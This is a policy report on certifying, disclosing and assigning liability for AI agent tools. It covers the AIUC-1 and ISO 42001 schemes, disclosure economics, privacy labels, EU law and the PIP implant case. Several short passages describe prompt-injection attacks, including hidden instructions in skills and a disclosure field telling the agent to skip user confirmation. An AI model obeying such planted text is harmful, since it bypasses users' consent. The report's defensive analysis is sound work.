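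The separation between advising clients and assessing them is uneven. An audit firm may not help a client prepare for its AIUC-1 audit, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS Marketplace, but AIUC itself helps clients prepare and then decides whether they pass. AIUC may do both honestly, but the auditor's independence protects buyers only in the work the auditor does. Certificate holders can also gain a say in the standard. KPMG announced on the same day that it had been certified and that it had joined the group of companies that helps shape AIUC-1.

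In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can spread false confidence, and it tells financial institutions not to treat certification as a guarantee of safety.

ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, separates the roles more clearly. Independent firms, not the standard's publisher, certify organisations, and national accreditation bodies approve those firms. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how the American body, ANAB, watched Schellman conduct audits before approving it. The process ran from the beginning of February to around the end of September. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the auditing firms. One of these firms, BSI, holds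 accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

### What the certificates leave out

An AIUC-1 certificate covers tools only through the agent that uses them. The standard recommends restricting an agent to approved MCP servers, and it requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent can make unauthorised tool calls. Monitoring approved servers for changes to their operations and scanning skills for hidden instructions are optional. The requirement to investigate suppliers names model providers but not tool developers. An agent could therefore pass while using a badly written plugin, as long as its other safeguards contained the damage in the tests.

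Tool updates also limit how long an agent keeps the combination of tools that was tested. If an agent has 20 tools, and each changes at random times about once a month, the first change will come after about a day and a half on average. With tests every three months, the agent would use the exact combination tested less than 2% of the time. AIUC sensibly recommends a targeted reassessment when an agent's tools change, but at this rate the reassessment would have to be automatic unless the agent's maker kept most of the tools at fixed versions.

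ISO 42001 certificates relate less directly to tools, because they cover an organisation's procedures. A company could have excellent procedures for approving AI products and still publish a plugin with a security hole, though the certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for fixing it. Sneider puts the first-year cost of certification at $180,000 to $320,000 for a company of 200 to 500 people, followed by surveillance audits at $8,000 to $15,000 a year.

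Other certificates cover people's knowledge. PECB (2026) runs British-accredited certification for people who implement or audit ISO 42001. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes a two-hour multiple-choice exam on MCP for developers, with a credential valid for two years. The foundation calls the exam "the first official certification" for MCP, so a developer who passes it could truthfully advertise as MCP-certified. Many buyers would take that to mean someone had tested the developer's server.

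Individual tools get much less independent testing. Sneider found in April that none of the active schemes certified MCP servers, of which GitHub hosted about 13,000. The closest was a Cloud Security Alliance project that scans servers, scores the flaws it finds and publishes the results in a community database, but no independent auditor verifies the scores. Some companies that sell gateways, which connect agents to many servers at once, have SOC 2 reports, but those cover the gateways and not the servers. Microsoft's certification does test individual servers, but it is the company's own review for its own products.

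### What it would cost to test a whole directory

Suppose a laboratory audit costs $10,000, near the low end of what older schemes charge for thorough work. Auditing one version of each of the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May 2026 snapshot would cost about $675 million. If each audit took one tester two weeks, the work would occupy roughly 2,900 testers for a year. Auditing four versions of each skill would cost $2.7 billion.

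Laboratories could cut costs by auditing only tools that can access money or credentials, or run commands. How much this saves depends on how broadly those categories are defined.

| Skills audited | Number | Price per audit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67,453 | $10,000 | $675 million |
| Those with signs of privileged access (85.06%) | 57,400 | $10,000 | $574 million |
| Those containing executable code (44.3%) | 29,900 | $10,000 | $299 million |
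| The most dangerous 5% | 3,400 | $10,000 | $34 million |
| All, with mostly automated tests | 67,453 | $500 | $34 million |
| The most dangerous 5%, with mostly automated tests | 3,400 | $500 | $1.7 million |

The 85.06% comes from Xiong and Zhang's June study and the 44.3% from the March count of skills with code, so both are approximate for the May snapshot. The 5% and the $500 are assumptions. Auditing only skills with dangerous access, broadly defined, hardly reduces the bill. Auditing only skills with code cuts the bill by more than half but would miss attacks written purely as instructions.

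A narrow definition of which skills need an audit saves most of the cost of auditing, but only if agents block unaudited skills from accessing money, credentials and the command line. Otherwise, attackers would avoid the audit by describing their skills as harmless.

Automation can cut the cost of testing by reserving people for the doubtful cases. When Gandhi and colleagues ran their scanner on 1,587 popular skills, it reported 59 problems, and three analysts confirmed 53 of them. In their tests, a step that checked each suspected problem against the skill's text and code reduced the false-alarm rate from 33.5% to 4.6%.

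At the same rate, ClawHub's skills would give analysts about 2,500 findings to check. If three analysts each spent an hour on every finding at $100 an hour, the work would cost about $750,000, or $11 per skill. But the skills on ClawHub are probably worse than those in popular GitHub repositories. NVIDIA's scanner flagged nearly half of ClawHub's skills, and checking one finding for each of those would cost about $10 million. Both figures are far below $675 million, but they would pay for much less than a full audit, because a laboratory that only checks a scanner's findings will miss whatever the scanner misses.

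The price also determines who can use the service. At the earlier value of $2 per user, a $10,000 audit pays for itself at 5,000 users, and a $500 test at 250. Full audits therefore make sense for payment plugins and widely used servers from companies that can afford them. For the other tools in a directory, a laboratory is more useful running a good scanner than performing audits.

### A common directory under neutral management

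Sellers who want to reach users of several agents now go through a separate review for each. Under one proposal, a neutral party would run a common directory, arrange one security test for each tool, and let every platform use the result. This would avoid duplicate work, and no single platform could hide a competitor's clean result. A withdrawal could also reach every participating agent at once, without each directory's operator having to notice it separately.

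A small version of this exists for agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that companies already in the alliance's public register of security assessments can now show their AIUC-1 certificates there. Listing a certificate makes it easier to find but doesn't involve repeating the tests.

Neutral management is hard to achieve. The Agentic AI Foundation is an obvious candidate because it looks after both MCP and the skill format, but Anthropic and OpenAI helped found it, and large technology companies pay much of the cost of such foundations. The App Defense Alliance has the same problem, because Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee. Competing platforms may stop any one of them from changing the rules in its own favor, but they all benefit from cheap tests and large catalogues. Small authors and ordinary users would need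 votes, and the directory would need income that the platforms couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome result.

Any mistake in a single test would also affect every agent. A malicious tool that fooled the test would pass everywhere, whereas separate reviews might catch it somewhere. The neutral body could reduce this risk by publishing findings from several scanners and letting each platform set its own threshold. Platforms should still be able to block a tool immediately on their own evidence, and report the reason to the common directory.

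### A public body as tester or accreditor

A public laboratory could test the free tools that nobody else would pay to have tested, but government pay and hiring rules would make it hard to keep enough skilled testers. If every tool had to pass through the laboratory, slow testing could also delay thousands of harmless updates.

Accrediting private laboratories is a much smaller job than testing the products directly. OSHA supervises about twenty laboratories, which test the products themselves. For agent tools, an accreditor could watch laboratories at work, as ANAB does, and send them deliberately malicious skills to measure what share they miss. The United States already has much of the infrastructure for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accredits the country's Common Criteria laboratories and has started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

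Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the American Common Criteria scheme, also collects intelligence by exploiting security flaws. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. NIST withdrew it years later, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a secret weakness. The agency that accredits tool laboratories should therefore have no interest in exploiting the flaws they find.

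Public accreditation also needs rules that require people to use accredited laboratories. OSHA's list matters to heater manufacturers because American workplace rules require approved electrical equipment. No comparable rule requires agents to use tools tested by an accredited laboratory. Governments could start with their own purchases, as they did with Common Criteria, and require that agents in public offices install only tools that such a laboratory has tested. Companies that sell to governments would then pay for testing, but the author of a free skill would have no more reason to do so than before.

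## Mandatory disclosure by tool authors

Under mandatory disclosure, a tool's author must publish certain facts about it, such as who wrote it and where it sends data, and faces a penalty for false statements. Buyers, or their agents, then judge the facts. The duty can come from a law or from a directory's terms. It is less demanding for authors than a laboratory audit.

### Why good sellers might disclose anyway

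In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will reveal the truth about their products even if no law requires it. Suppose five tools are worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 to a buyer, and each tool's author knows its value and can prove it for free. If all five authors stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $3, so the $5 tool's author publishes the proof and charges $5. The four remaining tools are worth $2.50 on average, so the $4 tool's author publishes too. The average falls to $2, so the $3 tool's author publishes, and then to $1.50, so the $2 tool's author does the same. Only the $1 tool's author stays silent, and buyers can infer from the silence that the tool is the worst of the five.

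This unravelling can also make a missing certificate a bad sign. If it worked for agent tools, a disclosure law would add enforcement costs without giving buyers new information. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, and several are doubtful for a skill directory.

### Where the argument breaks down

Proof usually costs something. If it costs $1.20 per tool, the two best tools' authors still disclose. The $3 tool's author would keep $1.80 after paying for proof but can get $2 by staying silent, so the three worst tools' authors don't disclose. A mandate would make them spend another $3.60 in total. According to Dranove and Jin, Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that a mandate is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. His result applies less well to a directory with malicious tools, where disclosure could prevent thefts as well as correct prices.

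The cost of disclosure deters fewer sellers if buyers misread some of what sellers publish. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that mediocre sellers then have more reason to disclose, because buyers may mistake them for better ones. If the cost is small enough, every seller discloses. Buyers would see more disclosures but could rely less on each.

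Some authors have nothing to disclose because they have never tested their tools. Suppose there are many tools at each of five values, from $1 to $5, and half the authors at each value don't know what their tool is worth. Buyers can't tell these authors from those who are hiding something, so a tool with no disclosure sells for about $2.57. An author who knows that a tool is worth $1 therefore gains by not disclosing it.

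A mandate can even increase this ignorance. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. A rule that authors must publish any scan they run would similarly discourage scanning. A better rule would require every author to run a particular scanner and publish its output.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling also fails when sellers can prove only part of what they know. A remote server's author can prove who owns it but cannot easily prove that it deletes users' files after processing them, so users cannot easily tell an honest author's promise to delete files from a thief's.

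Buyers also need to draw the right conclusion when a tool's author discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of inference with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or hide it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more from a high guess, and the receiver earned more from an accurate one. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1.

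In practice, senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so they guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and they hid more when they expected to gain more from silence. The problem arose when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Users of agent tools rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn which tool stole a password.

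Good sellers sometimes stay silent too. *Incomplete Disclosure* studied a voluntary scheme for restaurant hygiene grades and found that the better A-grade restaurants often did not disclose their grades, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants did. The best restaurants may have felt they had nothing to prove. A well-known software company might likewise skip a voluntary form, and a buyer who took that as a bad sign would reject a good plugin. Under a mandate, a blank form would mean that the author had broken a rule.

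A mandate can also require exact results. Voluntary schemes have to attract mediocre sellers, who do not want a label showing that they barely passed. *Coarse Grades* found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels from developed countries gave exact or finely graded results, while all five mandatory labels did. The sample of mandatory labels is small, but the pattern fits this explanation.

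### What authors could disclose

Software can check some disclosures against a tool's files or behaviour. For others, buyers would have to trust the author.

| Disclosure | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | Control of a domain or code account | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Permissions | Whether the tool attempts anything undeclared | Whether it needs everything it declares |
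| Data destinations | Which addresses a local tool contacts | Where the recipient sends the data next |
| Component list | Whether the files match the list and have known flaws | What a remote server runs |
| Test results | The tester's signature and the file's hash | Whether the author hid other tests |
| Incidents | Whether they match public reports | Incidents the author kept secret |
| Changes since the last version | Differences in files and offered operations | Changes to a remote server's private code |

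Disclosures are most useful when the agent's software can enforce them. If an author declares that a PDF skill needs no internet access, the software can block that access, so the skill can't steal from the user over the internet even if the declaration was false. However, some agents currently ignore the list of permitted operations in a skill's file. Enforcement also doesn't stop an author from declaring far more access than the tool needs.

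Declarations can help honest authors too. Koc and colleagues argue that a skill's risk depends on how its stated purpose compares with the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent uses it. If clawcall declared that it contacts the ClawCall service, a scanner would have less reason to block it for sending that service its own key.

A component list, often called a software bill of materials or SBOM, names the outside packages in a program and their versions. When somebody finds a flaw in a package, users can search their lists for tools that contain that package. This works well for local servers, but more than half of the skills in the March count of ClawHub contained no code. Many of a skill's risks come from web pages and downloads mentioned in its instructions, such as the page that Air Security's researchers changed after their skill passed review. A skill's component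 list should therefore include every outside address in its instructions.

A skill card puts facts about a skill's purpose and risks in one document. The idea comes from model cards, which describe the uses and limits of AI models. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub's reviewing system already reads the scanners' results and information about a skill's origin, then produces a card along with its verdict. This card is closer to a test report than to an author's disclosure, because the directory produces it. A directory could have authors declare a skill's purpose, permissions and data destinations, and print its own findings beside those declarations.

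Remote servers are the hardest to check, though special hardware may eventually help. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying its code. An agent could then confirm that a server was running the code its author had published. The open-source project described in the paper, cMCP, so far covers only the gateway between the agent and the server. It can show which tools the agent called and which rules it applied, but not what the server did with the data.

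Siddique also acknowledges that attackers with physical access have extracted the signing keys from fully updated systems, using a device that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness for disclosure by tool authors, because a dishonest author may own the machine.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The most influential evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants in Los Angeles. Inspectors had visited them for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and the county responded with an ordinance that required restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window from January 1998.

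Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness.

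Some cities in the county adopted the ordinance late. Until they did, inspectors there issued the same cards, but restaurants could choose whether to show them. Scores improved almost as much as under compulsory display. This may mean that a standard format is enough to start unravelling, but Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

The illness finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They also found nearly the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not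 changed their grading. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they corrected the statistical model.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but reported that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested the cards might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern and began before the cards existed.

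Losing the illness result also weakens the evidence on hygiene. Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out leniency. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or revenue. The revenue result still suggests that buyers respond to a simple grade shown when they are choosing, but nobody can safely cite the study as proof that grading prevents illness. Many officials have done so, and Ho and colleagues found that 61% of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades mentioned the finding.

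Where a warning appears also seems to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied the effect of posting San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst performers reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive another. A tool directory could likewise show a serious warning beside the install button instead of in a separate report.

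### Privacy labels in app stores

Disclosures about agent tools would resemble app-store privacy labels more than restaurant grades, because most would come from tool authors rather than inspectors. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and Google introduced a similar label in 2022.

In 2022 Simon Koch and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig tested the accuracy of Apple's privacy labels on 1,687 apps from the German App Store. They opened each app and recorded the data it sent without using it further. At least 276 apps, about one in six, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps collect data only when someone uses them. The violations showed that Apple had not checked the labels' accuracy when it approved the apps.

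Checking behaviour thoroughly takes a lot of work. For *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 366,685 iPhone apps but could not run all of them in full, so they selected apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. They then compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data those apps handled. A tool directory could save effort in the same way by running the tools whose declarations already look inconsistent.

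Comparing labels with privacy policies is easier but less reliable. *Honesty is the Best Policy* found that 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy suggesting otherwise. But many developers copy their policies from templates, so sometimes the label may be right and the policy wrong. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2024), which covers 1.1 million Android apps, found both under-reporting and over-reporting in labels. Over-reporting is a problem because an author who declares every permission as a precaution gives users little information about what the tool does.

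Developers seldom update their privacy labels. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51,364 of 926,240 apps in Apple's store had changed their labels over about four years. An unchanged label can still be accurate, as the study points out. But 41.7% of the changes added a statement that the app used data to track people, and the changes did little to make labels match the apps' privacy policies. Agent tools change much faster than this, so an annual declaration would often be out of date.

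Some developers under-reported because they could not see what outside components did with data. Component makers publish guidance on how to fill in the privacy label, but that guidance can be wrong. *Measuring Compliance Implications of Third-party Libraries’ Privacy Label Disclosure Guidelines* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the guidance for 107 components under 1,605 configurations, because what a component collects can depend on its settings. An author who followed bad guidance would publish a false label in good faith. A disclosure rule for agent tools would therefore need to separate honest mistakes from fraud, and directories could help by filling in whatever their software can detect.

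### Whether anyone reads disclosures

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people do not read most notices, often lack the knowledge to understand them, and face so many that each new one makes the others easier to ignore. Lawmakers keep adding notices because they cost the government little. Someone with 20 tools that each change once a month would receive 240 notices a year, which would take 20 hours to read at five minutes each.

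In a study published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Careful buyers can protect others by avoiding bad sellers, but so few of them read the terms that they would hardly affect sales. A letter grade in a restaurant window takes much less effort to read, which may be why diners responded to it.

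An agent can read all 240 notices and compare each with the previous version. It can also be consistently suspicious of blanks, unlike the players in the laboratory game. This is the best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but it assumes that the agent can judge what it reads and that authors describe their tools accurately.

Tool authors often describe their tools inaccurately or incompletely. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 with wrong explanations of what a parameter means and 3,093 with descriptions that left out what an operation returns. The study attributes these faults to developers who write the code first and the description last.

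Wang and colleagues found that among competing servers that did the same job, an agent had a 72% chance of choosing one with a well-written description, against a baseline of 20%. Their standard for a good description includes accuracy, so this preference rewards careful authors. But the model chooses from names, descriptions and parameters without seeing the code, so a false description written in the same style could be just as persuasive.

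Dishonest authors can also use disclosure text to attack the agent directly. Koc and colleagues note that agents may treat a server's descriptions as instructions. An author could write in the "data destinations" field that the user has already approved the tool and that the agent should skip the usual confirmation. Requiring longer disclosures would give dishonest authors more room for such instructions.

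Fixed fields avoid much of this danger. The author would tick a box for each permission and enter web addresses in a standard form. Ordinary software would check the answers and apply the limits before anything reached the model. Longer explanations could go to people, or to a separate model with no access to tools or private data. If the software also blocked any access the author had not declared, leaving a field blank would reduce what the tool could do.

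Tool authors could still change their tools to look better on the form. Dranove and Jin describe how report cards encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and cite a theoretical argument that sellers may neglect whatever a disclosure leaves out. If agents favoured tools with few local permissions, an author could move the sensitive work to a remote server and declare only a connection to it. The form would look better, but the user would know less about what happened to the data. Agents should therefore treat sending private data to a remote server as a major permission.

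### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest relevant law. It covers software and connected devices that companies, including foreign ones, sell in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting. A malicious update sent from an author's stolen account could count as a severe incident. The manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the problem to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity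 agency, so they do not automatically become public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

From December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also keep a machine-readable list of components, which only has to cover the packages the product uses directly. They must show this list to authorities on request but need not publish it. Most manufacturers can assess their own products without an outside laboratory. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

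The act largely exempts open-source authors who do not make money from their work. A hobbyist who publishes a free skill has no duties, but a company that sells the same skill, or offers it free to attract paying customers, may have them. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they cannot be fined under the act.

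EU lawmakers adopted the act in October 2024, before Anthropic introduced MCP or skills, so how it applies to agent tools is partly a matter of interpretation. A local MCP server that a company sells is clearly software, but a skill made only of written instructions may not be, because the act defines software as computer code. On that reading, more than half of the skills in ClawHub's March count would fall outside the act even if companies sold them.

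The act covers remote processing that a manufacturer designs as part of its product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. It would probably cover the server behind a commercial plugin that, like RADAAR's, forwards every request to its author's own server. A server that users reach only by entering a web address looks more like an online service, which the act generally leaves to other laws. Its author could therefore avoid the product duties while handling the same data.

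The United States has no general requirement for component lists. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to collect security statements from software suppliers and allowed them to ask for component lists. The office withdrew that memorandum in January 2026, and agencies now decide what to request. Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must still give a component list to the Food and Drug Administration when they apply for approval.

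The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a plugin seller that lies about where it sends data. Misleading omissions can count as deception too, but no federal rule lists the facts that every plugin seller must publish. For a hobbyist's free skill, only the directory can currently require disclosure, by refusing to list the skill until its author completes a disclosure form.

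## Who bears the loss when a certified tool does harm

How carefully a certifier works depends partly on how much a mistake costs it. Suppose a plugin that has passed an ordinary review still has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, and an extra $400 of review would cut that chance to 0.2%. The extra review would save $1,600 on average, four times its cost. But a certifier that bears only part of the loss saves only that part of the $1,600, so it will do the extra review only if it bears at least a quarter of the loss.

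### What determines the certifier's share

A certifier may bear only a small share of the losses even if the law makes it pay in full. If victims trace only one theft in ten to the plugin, the certifier expects to bear 10% of the losses and skips the extra review. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should multiply damages to make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability. The certifier would then owe $2 million for a $200,000 theft, which few testing firms could pay. A certifier with $30,000 in assets can't lose more than that, which is 15% of the $200,000 loss, so it would also skip the review.

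The certifier pays for every loss under strict liability, however careful it was, but under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. If courts treated the extra review as the required level of care, a certifier that did the review would owe nothing for the remaining 0.2%. Skipping the review would cost it s × $2,000 on average, so it would do the review if it bore just a fifth of the loss. But a court has to know which checks were reasonable, and for agent tools that changes every few months.

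Makers of agents have a similar incentive problem. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an agent that operates a user's account on someone else's platform. The agent's provider gains only part of the value of making it safer, so the provider invests too little in safety when others bear some of the harm. The paper proposes guaranteeing access to agents that meet a verifiable standard and letting platforms refuse the rest. Providers would then have a reason to invest in safety even if no victim ever sued.

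### Who pays under current contracts

The terms of tool directories leave most of the loss with users and tool authors. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) require an author to cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees if a third party makes a claim over the author's app. OpenAI provides its app tools "as is", caps its liability under the agreement at $100 and accepts no duty to monitor apps. Anthropic places a similar duty on authors and also requires them to provide a channel for reporting security flaws and to take reasonable care in investigating the reports.

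Users accept a separate contract, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which states that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that people use them at their own risk. Yet OpenAI verifies publishers and reviews plugins before listing them in its directory. Users are also responsible for transactions that OpenAI's agents make on their behalf. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan likewise leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

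A tool author's indemnity protects the platform and gives the user no direct claim. It matters only if someone first makes the platform pay, and even then the platform can recover only what the author can pay. If a court ordered a platform to pay $200,000 and the author had $5,000, the platform would recover at most 2.5%. It would recover nothing from an anonymous thief. Anthropic does not require a negotiated agreement for an ordinary listing, and its directory terms do not require insurance or a deposit. A platform that wanted real protection could ask for proof of insurance before listing tools that handle money, but not for harmless formatting skills.

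### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The best-known test of a certifier's liability involves breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a notified body, a private certifier that a government has approved, to assess the manufacturer. PIP appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004.

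From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with its own cheap gel instead of the approved one. TÜV inspected PIP's premises thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel. A French health agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. It had sold nearly a million implants worldwide, to an estimated 400,000 victims.

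PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved ingredients from its records but left its purchases of approved gel unaltered. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. They would have exposed the fraud if they had compared gel purchases with the number of implants made, or asked the only approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

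Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV for €40,000 over her implants, and Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body, as such certifiers are called. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court found that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it has evidence of a possible breach. The court also held that certification exists to protect the final users, and left it to national law to decide when they can claim damages.

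National courts then reached different results. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but accepted in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court had held TÜV liable in 2013 and an appeal court had cleared it in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018.

Two French appeal courts ruled against TÜV in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional award of €3,000 each, about €40 million in all. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the women's documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV at fault, but only for a limited period.

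In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, but sent the question of which losses TÜV must cover to a different appeal court. The court in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, a date before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have revealed it.

Final compensation can be much higher than the provisional payments. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards averaging €16,555 to 13 women. At that rate, the 13,456 women in the Aix rulings would receive about €223 million in total.

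TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) replies that the law required it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts found it was a victim of the fraud. Both points are fair, and they explain why TÜV was deceived about the gel. They don't explain why its auditors failed to notice that approved gel was missing from the purchasing records they had checked.

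A certifier of agent tools could easily make the same mistake. In more than half of its misses, skill-vetter detected the malicious instructions and then dismissed them. A certifier that passed such a skill without further checks would have the warning in its own logs, where a court could read it. But if only evidence of a problem creates a duty to investigate, a certifier can reduce its risk of liability by running fewer scans. Courts or regulators would need to set a minimum level of testing to prevent that.

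### European product liability from December 2026

The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or as an online service. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability, so a $100 liability cap would not block a valid claim under the directive.

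The directive covers only certain losses, and only private individuals can claim for them. These examples assume that a defect in a commercial plugin caused the harm.

| Harm | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The plugin wrecks a home heating system that it controls | Covered as property damage |
| It deletes family photographs | Covered as destruction of data |
| It lets a thief empty a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Probably not covered, because the loss is purely financial |
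| It sends private messages to a stranger | Not covered on its own |
| It corrupts a company's customer records | Not covered, because the data are for professional use |

The directive therefore leaves out much of what the ClawHavoc attackers tried to steal. Victims of theft may still have claims under national law, but they would usually have to prove fault or a breach of contract.

A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, including for any defective plugin it builds into the agent. Its liability is less clear when it only lets users connect an outside tool, because liability under the directive depends on whether the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. Making a connection technically possible is not enough by itself. Approving a tool and listing it in the company's own directory looks more like consent, but a court would have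 to decide.

An online marketplace can be liable in narrower circumstances. It must have failed, within a month of the victim's request, to name a supplier or a responsible company in the EU. It must also have presented the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the marketplace or from a seller under its control. A "Verified" badge might contribute to that belief. OpenAI forbids developers from suggesting that it has certified or endorsed their apps, which would help it argue that consumers would not believe this.

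The directive exempts free, open-source software that its author supplies outside any commercial activity, so most hobbyists face little risk of liability under it. A skill made only of written instructions may also fall outside it, since the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. Independent certifiers are not on its list of liable parties, so a victim who wanted to sue one would have to rely on national law, as the PIP patients did.

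### The position in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. But many states bar such claims for purely financial losses, so the loss from a stolen wallet would be harder to recover than the cost of a damaged heating system.

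Platforms can also defend themselves under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. In *Diep v. Apple*, users sued after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 230 barred most of their claims. The law did not bar claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, but these failed because the users had not set them out in enough detail. A directory's promises about its reviews may therefore create more legal risk than the reviews themselves.

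American courts have let some people physically injured by certified products sue the certifier. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a claim go ahead against Underwriters Laboratories over a fire extinguisher that had exploded. Two years later a California appeals court allowed a shopper to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. Someone who loses only money usually has to show that the certifier gave false information and meant a limited group, including the victim, to rely on it.

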